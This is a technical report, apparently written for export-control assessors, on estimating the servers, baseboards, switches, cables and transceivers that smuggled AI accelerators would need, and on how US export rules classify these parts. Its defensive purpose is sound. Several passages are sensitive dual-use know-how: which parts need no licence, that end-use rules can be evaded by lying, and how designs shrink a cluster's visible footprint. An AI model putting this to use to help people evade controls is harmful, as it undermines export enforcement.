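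The H100 version has eight modules and four NVSwitch chips, which let every GPU reach every other at full NVLink speed. It needs up to 6,860 watts of direct current at 54 volts, eight 16-lane PCI Express connections to the server's processors, and several slower management connections. The specification gives the mounting-hole positions and the part numbers of the matching connectors. It leaves cooling to the server maker, because that depends on each design's fans and airflow, and refers to a separate Nvidia design guide for the layout of the PCI Express connections.

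Servers for these boards are common. Norton and Ober wrote in 2022 that most of the world's large server manufacturers built HGX systems and that hundreds of thousands were in production. One reason for publishing the specification was to let makers of other AI accelerators use the same enclosures. Chinese companies also have experience building these servers. ServeTheHome's *Inspur NF5488M5 GPU Baseboard Assembly* describes one that Inspur built around a single HGX-2 board carrying V100s, and ServeTheHome also describes its successor for A100s. A buyer in China might therefore need to smuggle only the boards.

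Newer boards need more capable servers. Supermicro's liquid-cooled model for eight B300s has four 6,600-watt power supplies and eight built-in network adapters that run at up to 800 gigabits per second. A server designed for H100 boards would not be adequate for B300s.

Installing a board takes care but little unusual equipment. Lenovo's instructions for one liquid-cooled H100 server call for screwdrivers, including one that stops at a set torque, and fresh material to carry heat from the chips to the coolers. They also call for a service kit and a fixture, which Lenovo describes as mandatory for work on the GPUs or their cold plates (the metal blocks that carry coolant). After fitting the board, the technician may have to update the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. An operator without access to the manufacturer's updates could have trouble if the board and server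 don't match.

If press reports about DeepSeek are right, technicians have overcome these difficulties with Blackwell servers, though Nvidia disputes the reports. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* reports that Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested the hardware in Southeast Asia before dealers took the servers apart. Anyone who reassembled them would have known that the parts worked together.

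Weight can be used to check freight records. A fully populated H100 board weighs about 32 kilograms, so 2,048 of them would weigh 65 tonnes before packaging.

### Loose SXM modules

Loose modules need baseboards, and since about 2018 Nvidia has largely controlled their supply. In the P100 and V100 generations, server makers such as Gigabyte could build their own boards, and technicians fitted the heatsinks. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Switch Chips Change to the HGX B200*, the site's team bought a $350 torque driver to avoid cracking P100s, and had heard that Hewlett Packard Enterprise broke several V100s during assembly. With the HGX-2, Nvidia began to supply the board, GPUs, switch chips and coolers as one assembly.

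The switch chips differ between generations too. The B200 board has two larger chips in the middle, while the H100 board has four at one end, so loose B200s can't go on spare H100 boards.

Nvidia designs the switch chips, and contract manufacturers make the modules and boards. In 2023, Tom's Hardware's *Foxconn Produces Over Half of Nvidia AI Hardware* reported that the Taiwanese company Foxconn appeared to be the only maker of A100 and H100 modules. TrendForce (2023), a market research firm, reported that Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys was making H100 products and that another Taiwanese company, Wistron, was expected to get all the orders for B100 baseboards. TrendForce also reported that Foxconn had won orders for HGX boards. These accounts rely on unnamed industry sources, and orders move between companies, but they suggest that very few factories could account for a large number of missing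 boards.

The evidence that empty boards are for sale is doubtful. IT Creations' *NVIDIA HGX A100 8X GPU BASEBOARD*, a dealer's listing from June 2026, offers an A100 board without GPUs for $129,630. Another reseller, Anafrashop, uses the same Supermicro part number for a board with eight A100s, priced at about $153,000, and says that customers can't buy it separately. An empty board is unlikely to cost 85% as much as a full one, so the first listing may be mislabelled. Boards with GPUs are easier to find. MillionMiner's *NVIDIA HGX H100 8-GPU SXM5 Baseboard* offers one as a component with its eight GPUs, and the 360 boards ordered in the Gatekeeper case also carried GPUs.

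Third-party hardware can replace part of what a baseboard does. A seller on the Chinese marketplace Goofish advertised an adapter that lets an H100 module plug into a PCI Express 4.0 slot, according to Wccftech's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA’s Top H100 AI GPUs*. The module would then work in an ordinary server, but at half the PCI Express speed that an H100 supports. As reported, the adapter doesn't connect modules by NVLink, so a server full of them would be worse for tensor parallelism than one with bridged cards. It would still be useful for running smaller trained models. One advertisement is weak evidence that anyone could supply 16,384 working adapters.

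A capable manufacturer might try to design a complete replacement board. Wikipedia's *SXM (socket)* mentions that third-party boards exist, though most server makers use Nvidia's. Boards of the P100 era linked the GPUs directly, so a design without NVSwitch chips is possible in principle. Norton and Ober describe how a finished HGX board connects to the server but not how to wire the modules to the board, so the manufacturer would have to get that information elsewhere or work it out from samples. Chinese repair shops already transfer GPU chips from dead boards, as Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes, but designing a board with hundreds of very fast connections is a different kind of work.

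If an assessor finds evidence of thousands of loose modules, the next step is to ask where they came from. Someone may have diverted them before the factory mounted them on boards, in which case the operator still needs the boards. Or someone may have removed them from finished boards to make them easier to ship or harder to recognise. The empty boards would then still exist, perhaps in another shipment to the same buyer.

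### Parts of rack-scale systems

Compute trays removed from an NVL72 rack come without its NVLink switches. Every NVLink connection runs from the back of a compute tray through copper cables to the rack's nine switch trays, according to Nvidia's design guide for GB200 clusters (2025). Patel and Nishball count 18 switch chips, each connected to 288 of the rack's 5,184 cables.

A technician with a full set of parts wouldn't need to attach the thousands of cables by hand, because they come in cartridges that the trays plug into from the front. Getting the cartridges and switch trays would be harder, because they have few other uses. TweakTown's *NVIDIA is using Foxconn as the sole supplier of NVLink switches* repeats a Taiwanese newspaper's report that Foxconn is the only supplier of the switches for GB200 racks.

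The operator also needs eight power shelves per rack, each with six power supplies, and a liquid-cooling system for the GPUs and processors. Fans cool the remaining parts. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) write that GB200 racks are much more complex to deploy than servers with eight-GPU boards, and come in dozens of variants. So parts from different sources may not fit together. Nvidia helps legitimate customers with planning, installation and start-up, but a covert operator could hardly request this help.

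An operator who has only the compute trays might use each one as a small server. Each tray has its own processors and four 400-gigabit network adapters, so it could in principle join a cluster without NVLink switches. It would still need suitable power and coolant, and its GPUs would have to exchange data by slower routes, which would waste much of what makes the rack valuable for training.

Smugglers may prefer to move whole racks, in which case investigators or journalists would find complete systems like the GB300 NVL72 rack that reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data centre in November 2026. Its maker, Gigabyte, was checking whether it had shipped that rack to a customer in Malaysia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026).

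Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, may be easier to assemble. Gigabyte describes the trays of the Vera Rubin NVL72 as modular and free of internal cables. Nvidia says the new switches let a rack run when partly filled and let staff replace a switch tray without shutting the rack down. If these features work as described, an incomplete set of Rubin parts would be more useful than an incomplete set of GB200 parts.

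### Parts needed for 16,384 accelerators

The table assumes H100s for the loose modules and GB200 racks for the compute trays.

| What went missing | Servers or racks still needed | NVLink hardware still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 PCIe cards | 2,048 servers with eight slots | None required; bridges for 8,192 pairs or 4,096 groups of four would help |
| 2,048 populated baseboards | 2,048 matching servers | None |
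| 16,384 loose SXM modules | 2,048 matching servers | 2,048 baseboards with 8,192 switch chips |
| 4,096 compute trays | 228 racks with 1,824 power shelves and liquid cooling | 2,052 switch trays and cartridges with about 1.18 million cables |

An order for 2,048 ordinary servers could pass for normal business because such servers have many uses. An order from anyone outside Nvidia's supply chain for 2,048 empty baseboards or 2,052 NVLink switch trays would be strange, and the assessor could ask a few manufacturers whether they had received one.

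## Count the switches, cables and optical transceivers

A set of 2,048 working servers still needs a scale-out network before it can train one large model. For 16,384 accelerators with a 400-gigabit port each, Nvidia's standard design uses 1,280 switches and 49,152 cables. Both totals follow from the number of accelerators and the number of ports per switch, so an assessor can recalculate them for any number of missing chips.

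### How a fat tree works

The standard design is a fat tree, a layered arrangement of switches that lets every server send at full speed at once. A small one might use six switches with four ports each. Four of them, the leaf switches, each connect to two accelerators, eight in all. Each leaf uses its other two ports to connect to the remaining two switches, the spines. Each spine therefore has one cable from every leaf, which fills its four ports.

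Data sent from an accelerator on the first leaf switch to one on the fourth goes up to a spine switch and back down. Each leaf has as many cables to the spines as to its accelerators, so both of its accelerators can send data to other leaves at full speed at once.

If a switch has *k* ports, a leaf serves *k*/2 accelerators and a spine can reach *k* leaves, so two layers serve up to *k*²/2 accelerators. To add a third layer, the builder connects half of the second layer's ports to it. Each two-layer group then holds *k*²/4 accelerators, and the top switches can join *k* groups, for a total of *k*³/4 accelerators. *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (Cano, Brinza and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits for 64-port switches as 2,048 accelerators with two layers and 65,536 with three.

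The same layout determines the number of switches. For *N* accelerators, each layer receives *N* cables from below. Each switch below the top layer has *k*/2 ports for those cables, so each of these layers needs 2*N*/*k* switches. Top switches use all *k* ports for them, so the top layer needs only *N*/*k*. A full-speed tree of *L* layers therefore needs about *N*(2*L* − 1)/*k* switches and *L* × *N* cables. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (2026) counts cables the same way, with *N* links at each of three layers.

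The formula matches Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for clusters of H200 servers with 64-port InfiniBand switches.

| Accelerators | Layers | Formula | Nvidia's switches, from leaf to top | Nvidia's cables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2 | 1,024 × 3/64 = 48 | 32 + 16 | 2,048 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 2,048 × 3/64 = 96 | 64 + 32 | 4,096 |
| 4,096 | 3 | 4,096 × 5/64 = 320 | 128 + 128 + 64 | 12,288 |
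| 8,192 | 3 | 8,192 × 5/64 = 640 | 256 + 256 + 128 | 24,576 |
| 16,384 | 3 | 16,384 × 5/64 = 1,280 | 512 + 512 + 256 | 49,152 |

The largest jump comes between 2,048 and 4,096 accelerators, where the network needs a third layer and the number of switches more than triples.

### Two or three transceiver modules per accelerator

Nvidia's *Major Components* lists the parts for a smaller cluster of 127 B200 servers, which hold 1,016 GPUs. The network that carries the training traffic has 48 switches and 2,044 cables. Of these, 1,016 run from the GPUs to the leaf switches, 1,024 from the leaf switches to the spine switches, and four to the appliances that manage the network.

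Each of these cables needs an optical transceiver at both ends, but most of the transceivers have two ports and so serve two cables. The list has 1,536 twin-port transceivers for the switches, 508 for the servers and four single-port ones for the appliances. The total is 2,048, or about two per GPU.

A third layer of switches raises the ratio to three. The example cluster's 49,152 cables have 98,304 ends, which take 49,152 twin-port modules. Patel and Nishball explain that an H100 server with eight separate network cards takes eight single-port modules, while one with Nvidia's combined networking boards takes four twin-port modules. If every server in the example used separate cards, the cluster would need 57,344 modules.

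These ratios are useful if the assessor can see what a suspected buyer ordered. Three optical transceivers per accelerator suggest one large cluster, while two suggest a smaller cluster or several separate ones. A buyer who ordered almost none may be planning to use each server alone, perhaps to run trained models.

Copper cables complicate this test because they need no optical modules, although at these speeds they can only connect a server to a leaf switch less than three metres away. If the operator used copper for all 16,384 of those links, the example cluster would need only 32,768 twin-port modules, or two per accelerator, and would look smaller than it is to anyone counting modules. Nvidia recommends a rail-optimised layout instead, in which the eight GPUs in a server connect to eight different leaf switches. This lets a GPU reach more distant GPUs through a single switch, but the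 leaf switches are often several racks away, which makes copper impractical.

The 127-server list also has 16 switches for storage and another 16 for the two management networks. At the same ratio, 2,048 servers would need about 260 for each purpose, and probably more for storage, because that network would need another layer. An operator could use fewer of these switches with less harm to training. Nvidia's B300 design gives the storage network somewhat less capacity than full speed would require.

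### Why port counts matter

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators is too large for three layers of 64-port switches. The table compares 64-port switches with 128-port and 144-port ones, assuming one port per accelerator and a full-speed tree.

| Ports per switch | Layers needed | Switches | Cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | about 10,900 | 400,000 |
| 128 | 3 | about 3,900 | 300,000 |
| 144 | 3 | about 3,500 | 300,000 |

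A switch with 144 ports can replace 2.25 switches with 64 ports, which accounts for most of the difference. The rest comes from avoiding the fourth layer, which Cano and colleagues calculate increases the number of switches by 40% and the number of cables between them by 50%.

The 144-port switch is Nvidia's Quantum-X800. Shainer, Nvidia's head of networking, writes in *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* that its ports run at 800 gigabits per second. The 64-port switches in Nvidia's H200 design run at 400 gigabits per second. A network built with the newer switch would therefore need fewer switches and give each accelerator twice the connection speed, if the accelerator's network card supported it.

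For the 16,384 accelerators in the example, 128-port switches would halve the total to 640. The network would still need three layers, because two layers of 128-port switches can connect at most 8,192 accelerators. With 256-port switches, two layers and 192 switches would be enough. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) bases its cost comparison on a 102.4-terabit-per-second switch, which an operator could divide into 256 ports of 400 gigabits per second.

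An assessor who expects 1,280 switches could miss a network built from 192 newer ones. The number of cables changes much less, from 49,152 to 32,768, so it may be the better guide to the size of a cluster.

### How an operator could use fewer parts

The simplest way to reduce the hardware needed is to build several two-layer networks instead of one three-layer network. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, describes a design the same size as the example. Each server has eight GPUs and eight network cards, and each card connects to a different network, or plane. Each plane has 2,048 ports, the most that two layers of 64-port switches can support, so the eight planes connect 16,384 GPUs with 768 switches instead of 1,280.

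The drawback is that a GPU can reach only its own plane directly. To send data to a GPU on another plane, it must first pass the data to another GPU in its own server, usually over NVLink. This made almost no difference to training speed in DeepSeek's tests. When DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs, the cluster processed 272.80 billion tokens (pieces of text) per day with the multi-plane network and 272.52 billion with a conventional one. The design remains untested at full size because DeepSeek stopped at just over 2,000 GPUs, citing policy and regulatory constraints. It would also work less well with PCIe cards, since most traffic between planes would have to use the slower PCI Express connection.

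Another way to save parts is to install fewer upper-layer links than full speed would require, which is called oversubscription. With 3:1 oversubscription, a 64-port leaf switch uses 48 ports for accelerators and 16 to reach the spines. *RailX* (2025) notes that two layers can then join 3,072 chips instead of 2,048, at a lower cost. By port arithmetic, this takes 80 switches, whereas a full-speed network for 3,072 chips would need a third layer and 240 switches in total. But when every chip sends data to the other half of the cluster at once, each gets only a third of full speed.

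Large clusters usually keep the lower layers at full speed and oversubscribe the top. Patel and Nishball describe a Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, with eight full-speed "islands" and 7:1 oversubscription between them. If the top of a three-layer tree is oversubscribed *r* to 1, the leaf layer still needs 2*N*/*k* switches. The middle layer needs *N*(*r* + 1)/(*rk*), because more of its ports face down, and the top needs *N*/(*rk*). The total is *N*(3 + 2/*r*)/*k*. A ratio of 7:1 cuts the example's 1,280 switches by 34%, to about 840. Higher ratios save little more, because the total can't fall below 768 while the lower two layers stay at full speed.

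Usually only the gradients from data parallelism cross an oversubscribed layer. If every accelerator in the example sent all its gradients through the 7:1 layer, the exchange would take about 1.8 seconds per update instead of a quarter of a second. The software can shorten this by summing the gradients within each island first.

An operator can save far more by sharing ports. If eight GPUs shared one network card, as in Fire-Flyer 2, the example cluster would have only 2,048 ports to connect and would need only 96 switches. But each GPU would get an eighth of the network speed, which rules out some training methods and slows others.

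| Network for 16,384 accelerators | Switches | Cables |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 64-port switches, full speed | 1,280 | 49,152 |
| The same with a 3:1 top layer | about 940 | about 38,200 |
| The same with a 7:1 top layer | about 840 | about 35,100 |
| Eight separate two-layer networks of 64-port switches | 768 | 32,768 |
| Three layers of 128-port switches, full speed | 640 | 49,152 |
| Eight separate two-layer networks of 128-port switches | 384 | 32,768 |
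| Two layers of 256-port switches, full speed | 192 | 32,768 |
| Two layers of 64-port switches, one port per server | 96 | 4,096 |

Researchers have proposed layouts other than the fat tree. Cano and colleagues connect two layers of switches at random and let data make several trips up and down. In their simulations of 100,000 endpoints, this was 50% faster than a fat tree when every machine sent data to every other. *Multi-Plane HyperX* estimates that its layout costs 28% less per network card than a multi-plane fat tree. An unfamiliar design would be risky for a covert operator, so it is sensible to assume a fat tree, but the fat tree's part counts aren't a strict minimum.

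### InfiniBand and Ethernet

The formulas apply to both InfiniBand and Ethernet. The difference matters to an assessor because InfiniBand equipment comes mainly from Nvidia, while many companies make Ethernet switches.

InfiniBand has lower latency than Ethernet, so DeepSeek's engineers prefer it for latency-sensitive work. Its switches can also sum gradients in transit, so each accelerator sends its gradients only once, which is little more than half the traffic of a ring AllReduce. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that Ethernet had no equivalent feature.

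DeepSeek's engineers say InfiniBand is significantly more expensive than Ethernet and note that its switches typically have 64 ports, compared with 128 for Ethernet switches. The Quantum-X800 has since removed the 64-port limit for buyers of Nvidia's newest equipment.

In large training clusters, standard Ethernet often sends several large transfers down the same cable while others are idle. A fat tree has enough cables for every server to send at full speed, but only if the traffic spreads evenly over them. Nvidia sells a version of Ethernet, Spectrum-X, that redistributes the traffic. Spectrum-X connects the 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in Colossus, the AI company xAI's cluster in Memphis, through three layers of switches. Nvidia (2024) says that Colossus maintained 95% of full data throughput and that standard Ethernet would reach only 60%.

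The 60% figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the alternative, and well-staffed operators can probably do better. Patel and Nishball report that switches based on Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip perform about as well as Spectrum-X if the buyer has good network engineers to adapt Nvidia's communication software to them. These switches also work with transceivers and cables from any supplier. Even at 60%, exchanging the example's gradients would take only 0.42 seconds per update, compared with 0.27 at 95%. Mixture-of-experts models would lose more time because they exchange data more often.

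The largest AI companies have mostly moved to Ethernet. In late 2023, InfiniBand held more than 80% of the market for AI cluster networks, according to ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). By 2025, Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, the market research firm Dell'Oro found in *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). Dell'Oro attributes much of the growth to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI, according to insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025).

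InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 as customers bought 800-gigabit switches to go with Nvidia's newer GPUs, according to Communications Today's *AI network ethernet switch sales more than double in Q1 2026*. But Ethernet extended its lead again in the second quarter, Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports.

Nvidia now uses Ethernet for training traffic in its B300 design. Each GPU has two 400-gigabit connections, one to each of two separate network planes. If a switch, cable or transceiver fails, the GPU can still communicate at half speed, so the job continues. Two layers of switches are enough to connect the design's 512 servers, or 4,096 GPUs.

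Cisco (2026) has published a similar design for up to 16 racks of GB300s, or 1,152 GPUs. Buyers can choose switches with either Cisco's or Nvidia's chip, which shows how interchangeable Ethernet equipment has become. The formula can give too low a count for real clusters. It gives 27 switches for a single plane connecting all 1,152 GPUs, but Cisco's design uses 41, with 128 ports each, because many of the leaf switches' ports stay empty.

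The recommended version of Cisco's design has two planes, with 82 switches and 4,608 transceiver modules. That is four modules per GPU, so the ratios of two and three apply only to accelerators with a single port. Two ports per accelerator would also double the number of switches. Connecting 16,384 GB300s through two full-speed, three-layer planes would take 1,280 switches with 128 ports each, as many as the same number of H100s would need with the older 64-port switches.

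### The network's share of the cost

Networking probably accounts for about a fifth of the price of a cluster, excluding the building. Patel and Nishball (2025) estimate in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that a large cloud company pays about $190,000 for an H100 server, or $250,000 including networking, storage and other items. For a GB200 rack, the figures are $3.1 million and $3.9 million. The additional items make up 24% of the total for the H100 and 21% for the GB200. Epoch AI counts all of these items as networking in its model of data-centre costs, which somewhat overstates the network's share.

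The investment firm Bernstein separately estimates a similar share. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Bernstein attributes about 13% of total data-centre spending to networking, including the network cards, and only about 3% to switches. Excluding mechanical and electrical systems, which make up close to a third of the total, networking accounts for about 19% of the remaining spending.

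For 2,048 H100 servers, the additional items would cost about $123 million on Patel and Nishball's figures. DeepSeek's engineers estimate $7,500 per port for a three-layer network, which also comes to $123 million. The two totals match partly by luck, because Patel and Nishball's includes storage. The engineers' estimate for the eight-plane version comes to $72 million. Transceivers account for a good part of the expense. *Opus* (2026) uses a price of $879 for an 800-gigabit module, which has the same total capacity as a twin-port module. At that price, 49,152 twin-port modules would cost $43 million.

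A legal buyer would pay about $390 million for the servers, and smugglers' customers have probably paid more. The price of the network is unlikely to deter a buyer who can afford that.

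## Find out who makes the network parts and which are controlled

Someone who can pay for 2,048 servers can pay for the network too. Whether suppliers will sell it depends on how many companies make each part, where they are, and what the law lets them export. China makes most of these parts, and US law restricts them much less than accelerators. A country without an electronics industry has to import all of them.

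### Switches and network cards

Nvidia makes almost all InfiniBand switches, a business it entered in 2020 by buying the Israeli company Mellanox. An operator who wants InfiniBand therefore has to buy from Nvidia, its resellers or the second-hand market.

Many more companies make Ethernet switches. The most important part of a switch is the chip that forwards the data. Four American companies, Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco and Marvell, design the fastest of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Cisco and Arista in the United States, Celestica in Canada and Accton in Taiwan build finished switches around such chips, and so do Huawei, H3C and Ruijie in China.

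China's own switch chips are slower than the best American ones but may be fast enough. Centec, a Chinese chip designer, has developed models that carry up to 25.6 terabits per second. Nvidia's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual* lists the same capacity for the 64-port switch in the standard H200 design. An Ethernet switch with that capacity could have 64 ports of 400 gigabits, so 1,280 such switches could connect the example cluster. The newest American chips carry four times as much and would allow a much smaller network. The United States put Centec on a trade blacklist in 2023, which could make it harder for the company to have chips made abroad.

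Network cards are mostly an American product as well. Nvidia's ConnectX series is the usual choice for AI servers, and Broadcom, AMD and Intel sell alternatives. An operator who has only baseboards would need 16,384 cards, which are small and easy to resell. The online shop Newegg has listed a 400-gigabit ConnectX-7 from a Hong Kong seller, with delivery in about a week (Newegg's *NVIDIA ConnectX-7 HHHL Adapter card*). One listing doesn't prove that a buyer could get thousands, but it means a small buyer doesn't have to deal with Nvidia.

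### Transceivers, lasers and cables

China is strongest in optical transceivers. Nikkei Asia's *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech* names Zhongji Innolight as the country's top maker and a major supplier to Google, and Eoptolink as a key supplier to Nvidia and Amazon. American AI companies therefore buy many of their transceivers from China, and a Chinese cluster operator could buy from the same factories domestically. The main American makers are Coherent, Lumentum and Applied Optoelectronics.

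The parts inside a transceiver are harder to make than the transceiver itself. A laser produces the light, and in most fast modules a signal processor cleans up the electrical signal. According to Nikkei Asia, China has a nearly complete supply chain for transceivers, from materials to finished modules, but still relies on American designers for the main processor chip. I-Connect007 reports that the market research firm TrendForce expected Broadcom, Lumentum and Japan's Sumitomo Electric to together hold 55% of the market for the two main types of laser in 2026.

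These parts have been scarce since 2025. Nvidia reserved so much laser capacity that waiting times stretched beyond 2027, according to TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025). Yole Group's *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* identifies lasers as the most visible constraint. In 2026, demand for fast data-centre optics exceeded supply by roughly 30%, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained*. The lasers are made on indium phosphide wafers, which are also in short supply, and China restricts exports of indium. Circuit boards for the modules have been scarce too.

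The shortage is a problem for a covert buyer mainly because large customers have already reserved much of the supply. The buyer's own order would be small. TrendForce forecast that the world would ship nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 gigabits or more in 2026, up from 24 million in 2025. The example cluster needs 49,152 twin-port modules of that capacity, which is less than seven hours of world output. If each module has eight lasers, the order would take under 1% of the lasers the industry can make in a month. But a manager at one transceiver maker told Nikkei Asia that a single client's orders through 2028 would fill about 20 new production lines, and the company had three. A new customer with no record would probably wait a long time or pay a dealer more.

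There are ways around the shortage. Older 400-gigabit modules may be easier to find, because the largest buyers have moved on to 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits. Modules for links of up to about 50 metres use a different type of laser. Another option is linear pluggable optics, which leave out the signal processor and rely on the switch or network card to clean up the signal. I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* describes the industry's move towards these modules as a way to save power. They also mean a Chinese maker doesn't have to get the processor from an American designer.

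Fibre has become scarce too. A manager at a leading supplier told Nikkei Asia that data-centre customers had taken all of its capacity. Corning in the United States and Fujikura in Japan are expanding, and China has several large producers. Telephone and internet companies use the same kinds of fibre, so an order for a cluster doesn't look unusual. Many companies make short copper cables, including Amphenol in the United States and Luxshare in China.

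Co-packaged optics, which Nvidia and Broadcom are introducing, could make the supply more concentrated. They convert signals to light beside the switch chip, which reduces the need for plug-in transceivers. Buyers of these switches would depend on the switch maker for the optics as well, and an assessor who counted only transceivers would underestimate the size of their clusters. Bank of America expected co-packaged optics sales of only $100 million in 2026, so most clusters will use plug-in transceivers for some time.

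### How the chip rules stopped counting link speed

The United States once used the speed of the links between chips to decide which accelerators to restrict. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted chips that met a threshold for computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. That is exactly the speed of the A100's NVLink.

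Nvidia responded by making chips with slower links, which exporters could sell to China without a licence. These chips, the A800 and H800, did AI arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100, but their NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links did not prevent serious training.

In October 2023 the bureau closed this gap by replacing the old criteria with simpler ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). These depend on total processing performance, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each, and on that performance divided by the chip's area. Link speed no longer counts. The new criteria covered the H800, but they also allowed Nvidia to design the H20, a chip for China that calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink.

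### Servers that contain controlled chips

A restricted chip is still controlled after it is built into a server, because entry 4A090 of the US control list covers any computer, electronic assembly or component that contains even one chip above the limits (eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, as of August 2026). The entry therefore covers baseboards with their accelerators attached, eight-GPU servers and NVL72 compute trays.

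Many servers also fit another entry, for instance because they encrypt data, so the 2023 rule added paragraphs marked "z" to nine entries. A server with an A100 baseboard can therefore be classified as 5A002, as in O'Neill's affidavit, and still face the restrictions on AI chips. The rule also set a presumption of denial for licence applications for China, and for companies in other countries whose parent is headquartered there. A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

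No licence is needed to send a computer to China if its "adjusted peak performance", a measure of 64-bit calculation speed, is 70 weighted teraflops or less. A server with two ordinary processors and no accelerators is well below that limit. An operator with 2,048 smuggled baseboards could therefore import the matching servers legally, as long as the seller didn't know what they were for.

An empty baseboard is harder to classify. 4A090 wouldn't cover it because it contains no restricted accelerator. But 4A003.c covers assemblies designed to combine processors into a computer above 70 weighted teraflops, and an H100 baseboard with its NVLink switch chips probably qualifies.

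### Switches, cards and transceivers sold alone

The reason for control matters more here than the number that begins each entry. Items controlled for national security usually need a licence for export to China, but those controlled only for anti-terrorism normally don't, though they do need one for countries such as Iran and North Korea.

InfiniBand switches are the hardest to classify. Paragraph 4A003.g covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second in one direction. A 400-gigabit port carries 50 gigabytes per second. The control is for national security, and its licence exception applies to a group of countries that doesn't include China. On this reading, a fast InfiniBand switch would need a licence.

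But a note in the same paragraph excludes passive equipment, "network access controllers" and "communication channel controllers". Exporters must also check anything that works as a local network against the telecommunications part of the list, where entry 5A991 covers switches that forward packets of data and controls them only for anti-terrorism reasons. Whether an InfiniBand switch needs a licence depends on whether it is specially designed for combining computers or is simply a fast network switch, and the text doesn't make clear which it is.

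The manufacturer's own classification is the practical guide to which parts are controlled. Nvidia has an online form where exporters can look up a product by part number, but it offers the results for information only and accepts no responsibility for them. An assessor should check the exact part numbers on an invoice there and, if a case depends on the answer, ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling. Nvidia's manual for the 64-port switch lists a high-voltage power input "for China only", so Nvidia evidently designed the switch with Chinese customers in mind, but that doesn't show which entry applies.

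Ordinary Ethernet switches fit 5A991 more easily because they have many uses besides clustering computers. Paragraph 4A994.j, which applies to links above 80 megabytes per second, would also impose only anti-terrorism controls. Network cards appear to be the "network access controllers" that both computer entries exclude and that 5A991 lists.

Encryption can change which export controls apply to a network part. Entry 5A002 covers networking equipment that can encrypt data with keys longer than 56 bits. It carries national-security controls, though exporters can often use an exception for encryption products. Mass-market products that meet certain conditions move to 5A992, which has only anti-terrorism controls. Two nearly identical parts can therefore have different classifications. For example, Nvidia sells the same 400-gigabit card with encryption either enabled or disabled.

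Transceivers also fit best under 5A991, which covers digital transmission equipment faster than 45 megabits per second and laser equipment with wavelengths above 1,000 nanometres. The same entry covers single-mode fibre cables longer than 50 metres. Passive copper cables have no entry that obviously fits, which would make them EAR99, the label for goods that are subject to US export rules but not on the control list. Most transformers, power supplies and cooling units are also EAR99.

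| Item | Most likely entry | Licence for China because of the item itself |
|---|---|---|
| Server or baseboard with a controlled accelerator | 4A090 or a "z" paragraph | Yes |
| Empty H100 baseboard | Possibly 4A003.c | Probably |
| Server without accelerators | 4A994, 5A002 or 5A992 | Usually not |
| InfiniBand switch | 4A003.g or 5A991 | Depends on the classification |
| Ethernet switch | 5A991, or 5A002 or 5A992 if it encrypts | Usually not |
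| Network card | 5A991, or 5A002 or 5A992 if it encrypts | Usually not |
| Optical transceiver | 5A991 | No |
| Fibre or passive copper cable | 5A991 or EAR99 | No |
| Ordinary power and cooling equipment | Mostly EAR99 | No |

### Restrictions on uses, companies and countries

A part that normally needs no licence may still need one because of its use. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for many ordinary chips and computer parts if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a small warehouse. Fewer than 3,000 H100s are enough to reach that speed, based on Nvidia's published figures. The 2023 rule extended the requirement from China and Macau to every country under a US arms embargo.

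Because the requirement depends on what the exporter knows, a buyer can get around it by lying. A distributor who honestly believes that 1,280 switches are for a telephone company may break no rule by shipping them. Documents that describe the intended use are therefore more useful to an assessor than the classification number.

Other restrictions depend on the buyer. Sellers need a licence to supply companies and institutions on the US Entity List with anything under US export rules, even a cable. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and the server maker Inspur since 2023. For some listed companies, the restrictions also cover goods made abroad with American technology, and the October 2022 rule widened these foreign-made goods restrictions for 28 entities in China. A switch that is legal to sell to one Chinese company may therefore be illegal to sell to another without a licence.

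Separate restrictions apply to military customers. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* warns exporters that China deliberately blurs the line between military and civilian organisations, which makes these customers hard to recognise. Even an honest seller may struggle to tell whether a research institute or cloud company is buying for itself.

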